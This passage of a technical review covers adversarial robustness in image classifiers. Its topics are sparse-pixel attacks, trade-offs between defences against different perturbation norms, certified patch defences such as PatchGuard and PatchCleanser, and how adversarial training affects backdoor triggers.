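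Training directly on few-pixel attacks is possible, but good ones are harder to find. Under a limit of one pixel, changing either of two different pixels is allowed, but averaging the two changes gives a fainter change to both pixels, which breaks the limit. Ordinary PGD works poorly under this kind of limit. Zhong and Liu split the perturbation into a mask, which sets where the image changes, and a second list, which sets by how much. They update both with gradients and keep only the highest-scoring positions in the mask. They report that networks trained on these attacks resist few-pixel changes better than earlier networks did. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), the robust accuracy of networks trained on few-pixel attacks ranges from 0.0% to 61.7%, depending on the training method and the number of attack steps.

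### When the two defences exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that for some data, no classifier can resist both kinds of change. They use a toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong coordinate is correct with probability p and many weak coordinates have means of ±η. One attacker can shift every coordinate by 2η, and another can make any change with an L1 size of at most 2. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

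Shifting all the weak coordinates of an input labelled +1 down by 2η makes them look like those of the −1 class, while the strong coordinate is still +1 with probability p. Reversing the strong coordinate of an input labelled −1, which needs an L1 change of 2, makes that coordinate +1 with probability p, while the weak coordinates still look like those of the −1 class. The two attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution, so any answer a classifier gives is wrong for one of them.

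Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts of the image. If the strong coordinate can move to any of N positions, a classifier that relies on it can fail to locate it, and one that ignores it depends on the weak coordinates. The average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of real images, training against one kind of change gave some protection against another, but how much depended on the kind used in training. A network trained against L∞ changes of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and an L1 change of up to 2000/255 (about 7.8). A network trained only against the L1 attack had 66.2% accuracy under L1 changes and 53.1% when the attacker could choose.

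This asymmetry fits the gradient account. If every rate is small, the sum of all 3,072 is limited too, and the L∞ attack can shift the output at most about six times as far as the L1 attack can. A small sum limits the largest rate less tightly. An L1 attacker can change a single coordinate by up to 1, which is 64 times the L∞ limit, so the L1 attack could shift the output up to 64 times as far as the L∞ attack can.

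Training on whichever attack was worse for each image raised accuracy to 61.1% against an attacker who could choose between the two. A single network could have reached 66.2% if resisting both attacks involved no trade-off, so the trade-off lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

The cost was much higher for handwritten digits. A network trained against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together kept only about half its answers when the attacker could use any of them. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the problem to the first layer, which learned to compute

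$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\,(x-\varepsilon))$$

for a positive α. Most pixels in these images are black, and this filter sets any change smaller than ε in a black pixel to zero. Thousands of faint changes then have nothing to add up, but one large change still gets through. The filter also misleads gradient attacks, because the gradient at a black pixel is zero and gives no hint that a larger change would work. The network therefore looked more robust to L1 and L2 changes during training than it was.

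An attacker could also mix the two kinds of change, using part of each allowance. Against a linear classifier, this gains nothing over the stronger attack alone, because mixing 30% of one attack with 70% of the other shifts the score by the weighted average of their separate effects. On CIFAR-10, mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. This larger drop also agrees with the theory, because rotations and shifts move pixels rather than adding to their values.

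### Newer attempts to resist several attacks

Later work usually reports union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all the attacks tested. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) limited perturbations to 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. They found that a single pass of training on L1 examples destroyed much of a network's existing L∞ robustness.

Their method makes two versions of each training image, one with an L∞ attack and one with an L1 attack. If the network classifies the L∞ version correctly, they penalise any difference between its output probabilities for the two versions. They also train on whichever version has the higher loss. The best union accuracy was 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. The best union accuracy against several attack types not used in training was 26.1%.

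*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to this method and claims the best union accuracy so far at two sets of limits. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from the RobustBench ranking under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and claims that this exposes failures that a test with only one norm misses.

A network's design also affects how well robustness carries over to attacks under limits not used in training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks only on L∞ attacks and varied the design, most notably by replacing the step that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers. These changes improved robustness to L∞ attacks, and improved it even more for the unseen L1 and L2 attacks.

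### Limiting what one region can do

Defences against patches instead assume that the attacker can change some pixels completely but can't touch the rest. This assumption makes it possible to prove robustness instead of testing it. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the proof guarantees a correct answer, whatever the patch contains.

PatchGuard (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses a network in which each position on the final grid depends on only a small part of the image. If each position covers 17 × 17 pixels and neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, a 224 × 224 image gives a 26 × 26 grid, and a 32 × 32 patch can affect at most 6 × 6 positions, or about 5% of them. In a standard network such as ResNet-50, the same patch could affect every position.

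Capping each position's value limits the damage further. If every position can add between 0 and 1 to a class's total, the patch can raise the wrong class's total by at most 36 and lower the right class's total by at most 36, so a lead of more than 72 is safe. PatchGuard also discards a window of the grid with suspiciously strong evidence for one class.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) removes the patch's pixels before the image reaches the network, so it works with any image classifier. It uses a set of masks large enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is, and classifies the image once with each mask. If all the predictions agree, it outputs that prediction. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority prediction and adds every possible second mask in turn. If none of the second masks changes the minority prediction, it outputs that prediction. If no minority prediction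 passes this test, it outputs the majority prediction.

The guarantee holds for any image that the network classifies correctly under every pair of masks. One of the first masks covers the patch, so the network gives the right answer under that mask. If that answer is in the minority, it passes the second round because the patch stays hidden throughout. A wrong minority answer fails because one of the second masks hides the patch, and the network then gives the right answer.

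According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser has 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Karmon and colleagues' patches were about that size.

If every pixel changes, no mask can remove the whole perturbation, and the guarantee no longer applies. In the linear classifier with random weights, hiding a fifth of the photograph would reduce the attacker's shift only from 9.7 to about 7.8. PatchGuard's guarantee also fails, because a faint change to the whole image reaches every position on the grid. Neither defence makes the underlying network less sensitive to faint patterns, so there is little reason to expect either one to protect against more than its proof covers.

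### Adversarial training and backdoors

Adversarial training can make one kind of localized backdoor attack more effective. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) added a small trigger to 5% of the training images, all correctly labelled and from the target class. They compared ordinary training with training on PGD adversarial examples.

| Images | Trigger | Trigger success, ordinary training | Trigger success, adversarial training |
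|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 pixels | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 pixels | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 21 × 21 pixels | 3.9% | 65.4% |

On CIFAR-10, even a one-pixel trigger became more effective, with its success rate rising from 31.1% to 69.8%.

Weng and colleagues propose that an adversarially trained network relies more on robust features, and that a trigger is a robust feature strongly linked to the target label. This is plausible, because the poisoned images have correct labels and a robust network has fewer other clues for recognising them.

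The only direct evidence for this explanation is a set of gradient maps for ImageNet photographs, and one NeurIPS reviewer objected that it rested on a single example image. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks use different features and therefore learn triggers that consistently appear with one class. Weng and colleagues also found that switching off the blue channel in a small region worked better as a trigger after adversarial training, although they consider this a non-robust pattern.

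Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the effect of adversarial training on a backdoor depends on the trigger and on the size limit for the input changes used in training. With a 3 × 3 checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, L∞ training made the backdoor stronger as the limit rose to 12/255, where the backdoor worked every time. At 16/255 it almost never worked, but accuracy on clean images had dropped to about 70%.

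L∞ training worked much better against a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image than against a tiny checkerboard. With a limit of only 4/255, it reduced Hello Kitty's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%. Training on images with slightly displaced pixels cut the checkerboard's success rate to 3.03% but did not work well against Hello Kitty, perhaps because small displacements spoil a tiny checkerboard more than a large picture.

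The linear account may explain why L∞ training affects the two triggers so differently. Suppose a network has learned to raise a score by 5 when a trigger is present. If the trigger changes every coordinate in the image by 0.05, an L∞ attack with a limit of 4/255 can use the same sensitivity to raise the score by about 1.6, so training creates strong pressure to remove that sensitivity. If the trigger changes a few coordinates by 1 each, the same attack raises the score by only about 0.08, so training creates little pressure to remove it.

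Gao and colleagues then combined L∞ training with training on displaced pixels. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, a blended noise trigger still worked 22.88% of the time. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) nevertheless reports that research has generally found that robustness to certain attacks can increase vulnerability to backdoors. Given Gao and colleagues' results, that finding applies only to particular combinations of trigger and training.

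### Size limit or internal mechanism?

When a defence against one kind of attack fails against the other, that is weak evidence that the two attacks work by different mechanisms. In a linear classifier, every attack works through the same weighted sum, but a defence that keeps the sum of the weights small can still leave one large weight. In the toy problem, no classifier can have both kinds of robustness, whatever it does internally.

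The patch defences are even weaker evidence about what happens inside a network. PatchCleanser's proof would hold whether a patch activated one internal feature or thousands, because a mask removes the patch before the network computes any features. A small patch that changes each pixel by at most 8/255 is within the limits of both defences. Each defence is designed for changes within its limit, whether they work as one signal or many.

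The backdoor results mostly support the same conclusion. Both triggers worked because of poisoned training, and earlier experiments suggest that networks can learn a blended picture as a single feature. L∞ training with a small limit still stopped the blended picture but not the checkerboard, so its success seems to depend on how the trigger is spread over the pixels. The result at 16/255 complicates this, because training at that limit also stopped the checkerboard, which changes its pixels by far more than 16/255. That network lost so much accuracy that it may have become less sensitive in general.

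Some evidence also suggests that the two kinds of attack may have something in common. Tramèr and Boneh's best CIFAR-10 network had an average accuracy of 64.1% under the L∞ and L1 attacks. If resisting one attack were unrelated to resisting the other, the network would have resisted both on at most 41% of images, but it resisted both on 61.1%. Most images were either safe from both attacks or vulnerable to both. This could mean that the attacks exploit the same weakness, or just that some images are easier to classify.

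An experiment would have to vary the size limit and the internal mechanism independently to show which one explains the defence's failure to carry over. Researchers could make four sets of attacks on one network: spread-out and localized perturbations that change a few internal features strongly, and spread-out and localized perturbations that change many slightly. They would adjust the attacks until all four sets fooled the undefended network equally often, then apply L∞ training and test the same perturbations again. If the size limit is the explanation, both spread-out sets should stop working, however many features they change. Whether a set still works should instead depend on the number of features it changes if the mechanism is the explanation.

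A second test would cap each feature inside the network at the highest value it reaches on ordinary images. The cap should block an attack that relies on one extreme feature, whether a sticker or a faint pattern produces it, and have less effect on an attack that spreads over many features. Researchers would need to test the original perturbations on the capped network to learn whether those attacks relied on extreme features. They would also need to test new perturbations optimised against the capped network to learn whether an attack could succeed without them. Both tests depend on identifying the right internal features, which nobody can yet do reliably in a large image network.
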